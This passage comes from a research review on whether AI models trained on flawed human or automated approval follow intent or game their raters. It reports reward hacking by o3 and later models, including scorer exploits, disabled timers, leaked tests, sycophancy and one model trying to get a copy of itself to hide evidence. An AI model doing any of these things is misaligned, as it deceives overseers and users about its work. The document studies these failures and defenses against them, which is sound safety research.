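A preference for honesty can determine which answers the model learns to give when honest and simulated answers earn the same reward, but under the conditions of Theorem 5.1 their rewards differ. The reviewer who usually misses the security hole gives a higher reward to the false answer, so an agent that always answers honestly is no longer among the highest-scoring agents. Even if pretraining gave the model an excellent concept of secure code, the model will not use that concept to answer questions about such holes if training reaches the highest reward.

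An optimist could reply that real training doesn't get that far. Developers train on a limited number of examples, stop early, and usually penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. A model that starts with a tendency to report what it knows could keep that tendency if mistakes in the training data are rare enough. Christiano and colleagues agree, arguing that if training favoured honest reporting when the data were perfect, it would still do so with a small amount of error. They estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, training would still work at any error rate well below one in 10,000. If it took a billion examples, the error rate might need to be near one in a billion.

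Ordinary ratings are unlikely to be that accurate, because McAleese and colleagues' critic models often found faults in answers that raters had called flawless. But the estimates assume that training has to build the reporter from data. A language model that can already answer honestly when asked might need far fewer examples, and so tolerate more errors. Neither theorem can be used to work out how many examples it would need, because both apply only to agents that have already reached the highest reward in training.

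Developers can also reduce the number of learnable mistakes. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and having an AI critic point out how the person might be wrong. A reviewer who sees a note about /safedir_old could correct the verdict or decline to give one. Developers could look for the few examples that most push the model towards simulation, then relabel or discard them. If these measures removed every learnable mistake, training would meet the conditions of Theorem 5.2, and a preference for honesty could again determine the outcome.

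### Feedback that reads the model's internals

Friedl and colleagues' results apply to feedback that depends only on the agent's behaviour. An honest reporter and a simulator can give the same answer to every training question, but they compute it differently. A reward that also depended on the model's activations could therefore favour the honest reporter even if their answers never differed. The paper leaves such methods to future work. Cundy and Gleave's lie detectors provide a reward of this kind.

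Reading activations introduces its own problem of telling the model's beliefs apart from everything else it represents. *Two challenges for ELK* identifies this as a different kind of difficulty from those that most concern the Alignment Research Center. A model that has learned to predict reviewers represents both whether the file function is safe and what the reviewers will believe about it. As with the labels from Internal Coherence Maximization, developers can't tell the two apart by checking code they understand, so they might not notice if a probe had found the reviewers' beliefs. The probe could then reward the model for sharing the reviewers' mistakes.

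## How models generalize from weak or mistaken labels

Researchers need mistaken labels and someone who knows the right answers to test whether a model follows intent or simulates its rater. They have mostly met both conditions by creating the mistakes themselves. They have used small models in place of human raters, planted errors in answer keys, and trained models on code that passes its tests but doesn't work.

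### A small model supervising a large one

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model as the rater. They trained the small model on correct answers to half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and trained a larger model on those labels. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the larger model ends up more accurate than the small model that supervised it. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to measure how accurate it could become with good labels.

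Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy on test questions with known answers. A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as it would have with correct labels, and 0 means it did no better than its supervisor. In one test, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image-recognition network that was right 56.6 percent of the time. A classifier built on a newer network reached 64.2 percent when it learned from AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent when it learned from correct ones. Its PGR is 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42.

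For language, the team used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They turned 22 standard benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, into yes-or-no questions. On these questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, and even students with very weak supervisors recovered over a fifth. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was nearly as strong as the student, but close to none with the smallest supervisors. When predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person had preferred, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

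That last task is ordinary reward modeling, and its "correct" labels are human raters' verdicts. A student with a PGR of 1 would match those verdicts as well as a model trained directly on them, and matching the raters' mistakes would raise its score. The low figure therefore shows that a strong model has trouble working out what people approve of from a weak model's guesses, but it doesn't show whether the strong model would do what people want. The yes-or-no benchmarks come closer to measuring correctness.

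Burns and colleagues did not know why reward modeling went so much worse, but they raised its PGR by 0.1 to 0.2 by first training the student on the conversations as plain text, without the human verdicts. They think this made the relevant concept more salient and so easier to elicit with weak labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the same idea, in which training on weak labels draws out a feature the student already has while leaving its knowledge of other tasks intact.

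### When the student copies the mistakes

A student that copied none of its supervisor's mistakes would agree with the supervisor only where the supervisor was right. If the supervisor were right 70 percent of the time, for example, agreement of 80 percent would mean that the student shared at least a third of the mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on every kind of task.

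Changes in the student's accuracy during training suggest that it copied its supervisor's mistakes, although some of the shared mistakes could come from questions that both models find hard. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 on reward modeling and 0.15 on the language benchmarks, but the researchers could only find the peak by looking at the correct answers.

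The arithmetic behind the pointer argument suggested this kind of rise and fall. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels exactly would have a PGR of zero. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also recommends against training for too long on weak labels.

Larger student models copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though all were trained to imitate it. This supports the optimists, because the critics' argument implies that more capable models will copy more mistakes. Whether the finding carries over to human raters depends on what kind of mistakes those raters make.

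### Random errors and patterned errors

To study different kinds of error separately, Burns and colleagues built some supervisors whose mistakes the student could reproduce exactly and others whose mistakes were unpredictable. In the simplest version, student and supervisor were both linear classifiers for science questions that used the same language model's activations, but the supervisor had only some of the student's features. The researchers then compared the supervisor's labels with equally accurate labels with random errors. In a separate test with full language models, they added the supervisor's label to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?"

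| Source of the errors | Can the student predict them? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly flipped labels | No | Student far more accurate than its labels |
| Supervisor with some of the student's features | Yes | Student little better than the supervisor |
| The same supervisor, plus random flips | Only the supervisor's own errors | Student about as accurate as the supervisor was before the flips |
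| A small language model | Partly | Student better than the supervisor, but copies some errors |
| Supervisor's verdict written into the question | Yes, by reading it | PGR of 0.002, compared with about 0.2 without the verdict |

As with the 100 code samples, random errors don't distinguish the two strategies, so recovering from them isn't evidence for either side. The row with both kinds of error is more informative because training removed the random flips and kept the pattern. The student learned the labels its supervisor gave consistently, including the wrong ones, as Yudkowsky's argument about compactly describable errors predicts. A linear classifier is much simpler than a language model with a rich concept of what people want, but the team saw a similar effect when it trained full language models on labels that were wrong for the longest prompts. The models learned this simple pattern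 much faster than they learned a small model's errors, even though the two sets of labels were equally accurate.

The mistakes of a small language model are therefore a middle case, because they follow patterns that a large model has little reason to have learned from its training text. That text is full of people explaining what they believe and why, so a large model may predict a hurried reviewer's mistakes much more easily than a small model's. Burns and colleagues called this difference a major weakness of their analogy and warned that it could make their results look too good. They suggested checking this by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models.

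Their other main worry was that the GPT-4 models had probably read many similar questions, with answers, during pretraining. Knowledge beyond what people have written down might be harder to draw out with weak labels. The image experiment partly addresses this, because the newer network had learned from images without labels, but people can still easily name what is in a photograph.

### Letting the student disagree

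The largest gain in the 2023 experiments came from changing the training signal. Burns and colleagues mixed the supervisor's label with the student's own verdict:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's verdict

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.9 probability of being correct, and the student thinks it is wrong, which counts as 0. With α at 0.75, the highest value the team used, the target is 0.225, so training pushes the student towards its own view. The value of α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training. The student therefore learns the task from the weak labels at first, and its own judgment later determines much of the target.

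With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The student also copied fewer mistakes. But when the question contained the supervisor's verdict, the average PGR with the new method was still only 0.046. The method also relied on knowing that about half of the answers in each dataset were correct, and developers would not usually know this proportion for real requests. Because most of the target can come from the student itself, the gain is better evidence that the model's knowledge is useful as a training signal than that approval generalizes well.

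In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues have since brought the PGR close to 1 in a small experiment. The supervisor was a Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen base model with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days searching for better methods and reached 0.97. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used CCS to find a candidate for truth in the student's activations, then gave more weight to examples where CCS and the supervisor agreed. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated when the supervisor was likely wrong and corrected its labels.

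The best method also worked on mathematics and code. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's judgments before training were poorer. The team tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain of half a point was within the noise.

The agents could submit unlimited predictions and see the PGR each time, and they exploited this and other weaknesses. On mathematics, for example, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so they could score well without using the supervisor's labels or the student's knowledge. Wen and colleagues therefore used those datasets only to test whether methods transferred. A PGR of 0.97 shows that a determined search can find a method that works for one pair of small models. It provides little evidence about what a large model learns from mistaken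 approval when nobody intervenes, and the half-point gain is not yet evidence that the methods work at commercial scale.

### Training only on cases that people can check

Developers could avoid many mistaken labels by asking people to judge only easy cases and relying on the model to generalize to hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models often do this well. They sorted questions by seven measures of difficulty, six based on people, such as school grade level, and one based on a model's own errors. Models trained on easy questions sometimes did as well on hard ones as models trained on correctly answered hard questions. Hase and colleagues argued that collecting easy data can be the better choice even when only hard cases matter, because labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes.

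In the chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, models trained only on puzzles that people find easy improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. On the language benchmarks, adding harder examples with correct labels generally raised accuracy. So correct labels on easy cases are useful, but they do not reliably bring out everything a model can do.

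Difficulty is also only part of the problem with the file function, because it looks easy to a reviewer, who confidently approves it by mistake. Hard and easy exam questions usually call for the same kind of thing, a correct answer, so good results on hard ones don't show whether a model that learned from easy functions would write secure code.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested more directly for such confusions in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They trained reward models on one kind of data and tested them on another, using 69 pairs of training and test conditions. By default, the reward models learned to favour answers in the style of characters who resembled internet text, rather than to judge whether an answer followed its instructions. Techniques that used the models' internal representations generalized better than ordinary fine-tuning, but still often confused following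 instructions with other behaviour that had accompanied it in training.

This result supports the optimists' claim that concepts from pretraining shape what a model learns from feedback. But the concept the models learned was neither what people wanted nor what a rater would approve, so the result doesn't fully support either camp. A model can already have many concepts that fit the training data, and the most salient may be one nobody was worried about. The experiments used reward models from 2023, so they don't show how often more capable models make the same mistake.

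### When the model gives a wrong answer but still represents the right one

A model can learn to copy a rater's mistakes without losing its knowledge of the correct answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studied models trained to make errors when a certain cue was present. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), simple probes could recover the correct answers from the models' activations even when their written answers were wrong. As the critics would expect, the models learned the obvious pattern in these errors, but they learned it as a rule about what to answer and still represented the truth internally.

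Burns and colleagues found that training on weak labels can even make correct answers easier to extract from a model's activations. A linear probe fitted to a large model's activations using correct answers was right 72 percent of the time on average. After they trained the model on a weak supervisor's labels, a new probe was right 78 percent of the time. Training the whole model on correct answers instead gave 82 percent. The weak labels evidently helped organise the model's knowledge around the task, although its own answers still contained some of the supervisor's mistakes.

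Neither finding shows that the model will use this knowledge when it answers. Both are more encouraging for people who want to train on a model's knowledge or use it to correct ratings, because the model retains the knowledge despite the mistaken labels. However, finding it with those probes required correct answers, which developers would not have for the cases their raters get wrong.

### Asking for the mistake during training

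Developers may know that their ratings reward some bad behaviour but be unable to afford better ones. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt and removing the request when they tested the model. If the user has asked for code that passes only one test, a model that writes such code is following instructions, so rewarding it need not teach the model to do so unasked.

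They tried this with Qwen 2 7B, a base model, on programming problems where every training answer hard-coded the result that the visible test required. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the scoring procedure instead of doing the task. Ordinary training on these answers taught the model to hack. With the added request, it hacked less and wrote more code that also passed two hidden tests. With two of the four requests, it became better at writing correct code than before training, although it had seen no honest solutions. Adding unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the prompt.

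The method also worked against other patterned errors. In one dataset of restaurant reviews, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores. Telling Llama 3 8B during training to score such reviews highly recovered most of the accuracy that it would otherwise have lost when the pattern was reversed. In another experiment, the user was always right about a mathematics problem, which taught Gemma 2B to agree with users even when they were wrong. Telling the model during training that the user was correct reduced this tendency, but "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

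One possible explanation is that if a request already makes the model behave badly, training has little left to change. In four cases, requests that produced more of the bad behaviour before training tended to give better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But in the Qwen experiment, none of the requests made the model hack before training, and they still helped. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that such prompts often fail to produce the behaviour they are supposed to guard against, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests.

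These experiments count against the strongest form of the critics' view. The models learned different things from the same rewarded answers depending on whether the request was included, so what a model learns from approval depends partly on how it interprets that approval. But the developer has to know what the error is to request it. A developer who could write "check only the first characters of the path" could also correct the reviewer's verdict on the file function. A vague request for code that a careless reviewer would accept might cover unknown errors, but specific requests worked better than vague ones in the restaurant experiment.

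Inoculation can also give only partial protection. In a separate 2025 paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, researchers trained models on insecure code and found that the system prompt "You write secure code" could still bring out bad behaviour after inoculation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide such behaviour until something in the context triggers it. A model that passes ordinary tests may have learned to misbehave only in certain contexts, as the models with cue-dependent errors did.

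### Telling the model in advance what the reward endorses

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and told it about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated situations, including some that tempted them to blackmail people or frame a colleague. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. When an inoculation prompt said that reward hacking (cheating of this kind) was acceptable in this case, models still cheated, but they scored about as well in the unrelated situations as models that had never learned to cheat.

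Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same belief before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as helping developers find and fix weaknesses. The model defended this belief when questioned and in adversarial debate, and it rated its own cheating more favourably. But after reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models given neither the documents nor the prompt.

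So a model can state that the reward is for something harmless and still learn the harmful lesson from it. The documents did steer later learning when they linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, which the model had not previously associated with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add a new association but do not easily override an old one. The documents had made the model somewhat worse on one test before any reinforcement learning, though the main result held when the researchers excluded that test. Replications of inoculation prompting itself have had mixed results, and Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

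This makes the source of the model's understanding important to the optimists' argument. A concept that a model absorbed from millions of human documents may guide learning in a way that a recently added belief does not. The same influence would work against developers whenever they want to change the model's existing associations.

### Honest answers reached by suspect reasoning

Training can also go wrong when every rewarded answer is right. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 forum post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, reverses the inoculation method. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test, and a system prompt encouraging it to pass the tests by any means. The model hacked 28 percent of the time. The researchers discarded the hacks, checked the remaining answers by hand, and trained the model on 146 honest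 solutions with the encouraging prompt removed.

The model then hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the encouraging prompt in the training data, the same honest solutions made it hack less. The likely cause is the reasoning the model had written before each solution. It mentioned the tests in half of these passages and stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, even though the final code was honest. Because the training data left out the prompt that had encouraged this focus on tests, the model learned it as normal behaviour.

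*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports a more mixed effect in other models. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often. But in every case, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The researchers doubt that this mechanism explains why commercial models hack.

Alex Turner, who worked on the experiment and had long argued for the shaping view, counted the result as a success for that view because what the model learned depended on how it had reached the rewarded answers. But the result also means that rewarding correct answers can strengthen a bad habit if the model was reasoning about the tests when it reached them.

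One commenter pointed out that the experiment shows only that training on written reasoning makes a model more likely to write similar reasoning. Turner's shaping view also holds that rewards strengthen the hidden computation behind an answer, but an update could in principle strengthen any easier computation that produces the same words. Training on the same solutions with the written reasoning removed would help separate these claims, and the researchers agreed it was worth trying.

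## Whether trained models act on the intent they can state

The experiments on mistaken labels mostly used small models and errors that researchers had planted. Developers train commercial models at full scale, on several kinds of reward at once, and these models understand requests well enough to explain what a user wanted. An outsider can get another kind of evidence by asking such a model whether its work matched the request, then comparing the answer with what the model did.

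### Cheating on automatically scored tasks

METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, made this comparison in June 2025. Its report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, focuses on o3, an OpenAI model released that spring. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program to run on a graphics chip. The scorer timed the program and compared its output with a known correct answer. o3's program searched the scorer's memory for that answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the program appeared to take almost no time.

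METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its exploits matched what users wanted.

The exploits were common in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and rare in HCAST, a much larger set of software tasks:

| Task | Runs with an exploit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Make a model-training script faster | 21 of 21 | Computing the result in advance and storing it |
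| Build a system that solves programming contests | 12 of 28 | Replacing the scorer with one that always gives full marks |
| Write a fast program for a graphics chip | 6 of 24 | Copying the scorer's answer |
| All RE-Bench tasks counted | 39 of 128 | |
| All HCAST tasks | 8 of 1,087 | Hiding data in an extra field of a list |

METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, which made the scorer easier to bypass and may have prompted it to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. METR probably missed some cases, since each of its two detection methods missed exploits that the other caught. It also counted some doubtful ones; in the contest task, o3 often tried to read leaked answers that did not exist.

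Human testers had a financial incentive to get high scores on METR's tasks, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. The testers also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

### Whether o3 had the intent in mind

A model might recognise a cheat when asked about it but not consider the question while working, so METR tried stating the intent in advance. With the original prompt for the training-script task, o3 planned an exploit in 16 of 20 runs. When METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended, it planned one in 19. The number was 16 with "Please do not cheat" and 14 with "Please do not reward hack". Finally, METR told o3 that researchers would use the script in work on Alzheimer's disease and asked it to take no shortcuts, and it still planned an exploit in 14 runs. With so few runs, differences of two or three could easily be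 chance.

These results are hard to reconcile with Loosemore's expectation that a machine that understood its makers' objection would treat its own plan as a mistake. o3 could identify the plan as unwanted, but a request to avoid such plans made little difference. METR allows that o3 may have treated the tests as a game where unconventional solutions were part of the challenge. Even so, the prompt stated the designer's wishes, and o3 usually didn't follow them.

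The results are less informative about human approval. o3 received no reward in METR's tests, so METR infers that the model had learned to cheat during training and carried the habit over. The tests are more like the settings where developers reward high automatic scores than the settings where they train a model to comply with instructions. If o3's training had often rewarded exploits, the shaping view would also predict that o3 became good at finding them. METR thinks that more compliance training in more varied settings might be enough to stop the cheating. But it also expects a similar problem wherever developers use reinforcement learning, because a model can earn reward by convincing a judge as well as by exploiting a flaw in a test.

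*2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* argues that o3's cheating does not show that the model wanted high scores for their own sake. A model that has learned to look for the scorer's stored answer may do so out of habit wherever it finds a scorer.

### Approval from real people

The 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues involved human judges but used much weaker models. Besides the programming test described earlier, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Each question had two options, and the 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which was correct. They could consult the passage and earned a bonus for being right. The team trained one version of the model with a reward model that imitated careful judgments of such arguments, and the other with a general reward model they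 had trained on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Easiest tests (programming) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

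Correctness barely changed in any of the three rows. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time after the model was trained. They put in at least as much effort as before training, still using the full three minutes on the passages, spending slightly longer on the programs and writing slightly more tests for them.

The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. On the passages, the models invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. Before training, wrong programs usually failed the first test a reviewer tried. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests, which the model had never seen. These programs were also less readable, so reviewers had to rely more on testing. The model learned from two easy tests per problem, and what it learned also worked on tests that human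 reviewers wrote later, so it did more than repeat the particular errors its raters had approved.

Wen and colleagues did not establish whether the models knew that their answers were wrong. They tried a detector based on a model's activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' models. The models may not have known that their answers were wrong, or the detector may have been unsuited to the task.

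OpenAI ran into the problem in a commercial product, ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

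OpenAI's written principles for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage flattery, and the company trains its models to apply them. The GPT-4o update is therefore closer than METR's tests to the case at issue, in which people's approval conflicts with an intent that developers have stated. OpenAI did not report asking GPT-4o whether flattery was wanted, so the case does not show that the model knew it was unwanted. The update also combined several signals, and OpenAI could not say how much each contributed.

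Users' approval skewed the model's training and also misled its developers. Before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the users had responded well. A trial that measures what users like can't detect a fault that comes from training the model on those same preferences.

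Before fully withdrawing the flattering model, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing text that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and reported that this removed much of the harm. The model could evidently behave better when its instructions changed, unlike o3 on the training-script task.

### A request for an odd number

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a very small test built to study how o3 came to pursue high scores. A user asks for a random number of one kind, such as an odd one, but the prompt also contains what looks like a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewards even numbers. The researchers compared the o3 that OpenAI released with an early and a late version from a stage of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training.

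The late version followed the hint more often than the early one. Training made the model more likely to follow the hint when the researchers named the data field "score" or "grade", but the model ignored it when the name suggested something to avoid, such as "cost" or "loss". So it was not simply copying whatever stood out in the prompt. When the researchers wrote the hint in a programming language designed to be unreadable, the late version decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it.

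The researchers next told the model that using the hint would be misaligned and that they didn't want it to do so. The late version still sometimes used the hint. Warning it that a human would read its reasoning after any violation did not completely stop this either. In some runs, it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

In this reasoning, the late version considered many interpretations of what the test was really about, and sometimes concluded that its developers wanted to see whether it was cunning enough. Training may therefore have changed how it interpreted requests as well as whether it obeyed them, which complicates the idea that the model knew one thing and did another. A model like this could state the intent correctly when asked directly, yet reach a more rewarding interpretation while working.

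The released o3 followed the hint less than the late version did, which fits the optimists' view that further training can correct the habit. One commenter on the post thought the correction had mostly worked for the right reasons. Another pointed out that o3 still cheated in real use, and that when it didn't follow the hint, it often reasoned at length about whether someone was testing its alignment. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could misbehave when it doesn't suspect one.

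They also disagreed about the late version's motives. One participant argued that a model with a hidden long-term plan would be foolish to cheat so openly, because developers could easily train the cheating away. Another replied that such a model would have little to lose, because nothing in its training so far had penalised looking bad and developers rarely respond to small offences with the kind of retraining that would remove a hidden goal. The second participant summed up the late version's motives as "we can't tell what it is".

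### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In a prompt, a model can doubt any claim about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, got around this by changing the model's beliefs with artificial documents, as Jose and Stastny did. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained one copy of a model on documents in which graders reward a compact way of writing Python loops, called list comprehensions, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops. A second copy learned the reverse. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured

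grader gap = comprehension rate of the copy whose grader likes them − comprehension rate of the copy whose grader dislikes them

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent. The gap is then 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that always wrote comprehensions out of habit would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the leadership's preferences would have a negative gap. The disagreement between the two authorities matters because a model that had read only about the grader's preferences might assume that users shared them.

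Højmark and colleagues applied this to several versions of o3 from different points in its capability training, and the gap grew as training went on. When they set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed small and fairly flat. So training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

A repeat of the experiment tested honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish the task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The model's beliefs about what graders rewarded had little effect on the early version's honesty but a large effect on the late version's.

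The team tested the measure on models with known habits. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. The trained model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less for a second model, which had picked up cheating less thoroughly. The team also trained three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the measure correctly identified whom each was trying to please.

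This is better evidence than METR's that a model can learn to predict approval in general, because a fixed trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, would not change direction when the model's beliefs about the grader changed. But the evidence comes from versions of o3 that had received no safety training. A model that behaves this way may value the grader's approval for its own sake or only use it to protect some other aim, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

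### Newer models

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the abilities of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software setup (METR, 2026). In one task, Sol revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its trial submissions. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs. Counting them as failures, as it normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 hours to more than a year, because METR then had no data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures reliable. The scoring decision reflects the distinction between approval and correctness, since the automatic scorer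 had approved the runs but METR judged that they weren't what the tasks called for.

OpenAI also acknowledges that the problem persists. Its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies the model's release, describes "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as quoted by R&D World. Anthropic's cards describe related behaviour, according to Højmark and colleagues. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's activations found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. That figure is not a rate of cheating, because a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect what it did.

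Some results are better. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card for another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from programming problems with no honest solution. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of them, and still cheated on 20 percent when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 percent without the instruction and 37.5 percent with it. On impossible tasks that required operating a computer's screen, the instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 percent, while Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24 to 31.6 percent with the same instruction. A stated intent therefore influenced Mythos Preview much more than Opus 4.6 or o3.

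Tests that can be passed only by cheating exaggerate how often models cheat in ordinary use. Optimists can point to HCAST, where o3 cheated in fewer than one run in a hundred, and to inoculation prompting, which reduces what a model learns from rewarded cheats. In December 2025, OpenAI reported seeing the most worrying misbehaviour only in stress tests, but by June 2026 it had told METR about incidents in its internal use of Sol, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

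METR found it partly reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly. OpenAI had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look good, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught the incidents, so METR expected that the monitoring would also have caught worse misbehaviour. METR would worry more if the next model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to hide it. A falling rate of detected cheating could mean that models follow intent more closely, or that they have become better at predicting what monitors will notice.

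### Asking the model to confess

If a model knows that it has departed from the intent, asking it separately might reveal this even when its answer doesn't. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report such departures. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a report. In the report, the model lists what the answer should have achieved, including what the user only implied, says whether the answer achieved it, and notes any doubts. A second reward model scores the report only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model can be rewarded both for an answer that cheats and for admitting that it cheated.

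Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4 percent of cases on average. That figure appears to be a share of all answers, not just those that broke instructions. For example, if the model had misbehaved in a fifth of its answers, it would have failed to confess 22 percent of those violations. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to confess to real confusion, when instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake.

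The most informative experiment used a weak judge. Users asked for texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training continued, the judge caught fewer violations. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation.

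*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares chances of success to explain why a model might cheat on a task and then confess honestly. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10 percent chance of passing and a cheat has a 50 percent chance, so cheating earns more reward on average. In the confession, a denial may also have a 50 percent chance of fooling the judge. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the judge can easily check a specific admission. An honest confession earns more than a denial if it succeeds more than half the time.

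The file function is a good candidate for this method. A model that knew about the hole could name a file in /safedir_old, and the judge could run the function and see that it opens the file. The argument works only for faults that a judge can recognise once someone points them out. If the judge would reject a true admission more often than a false denial, training would favour the denial, for the reason Friedl and colleagues give in their theorem on learnable mistakes. The method also couldn't reveal the hole if the model didn't know about it.

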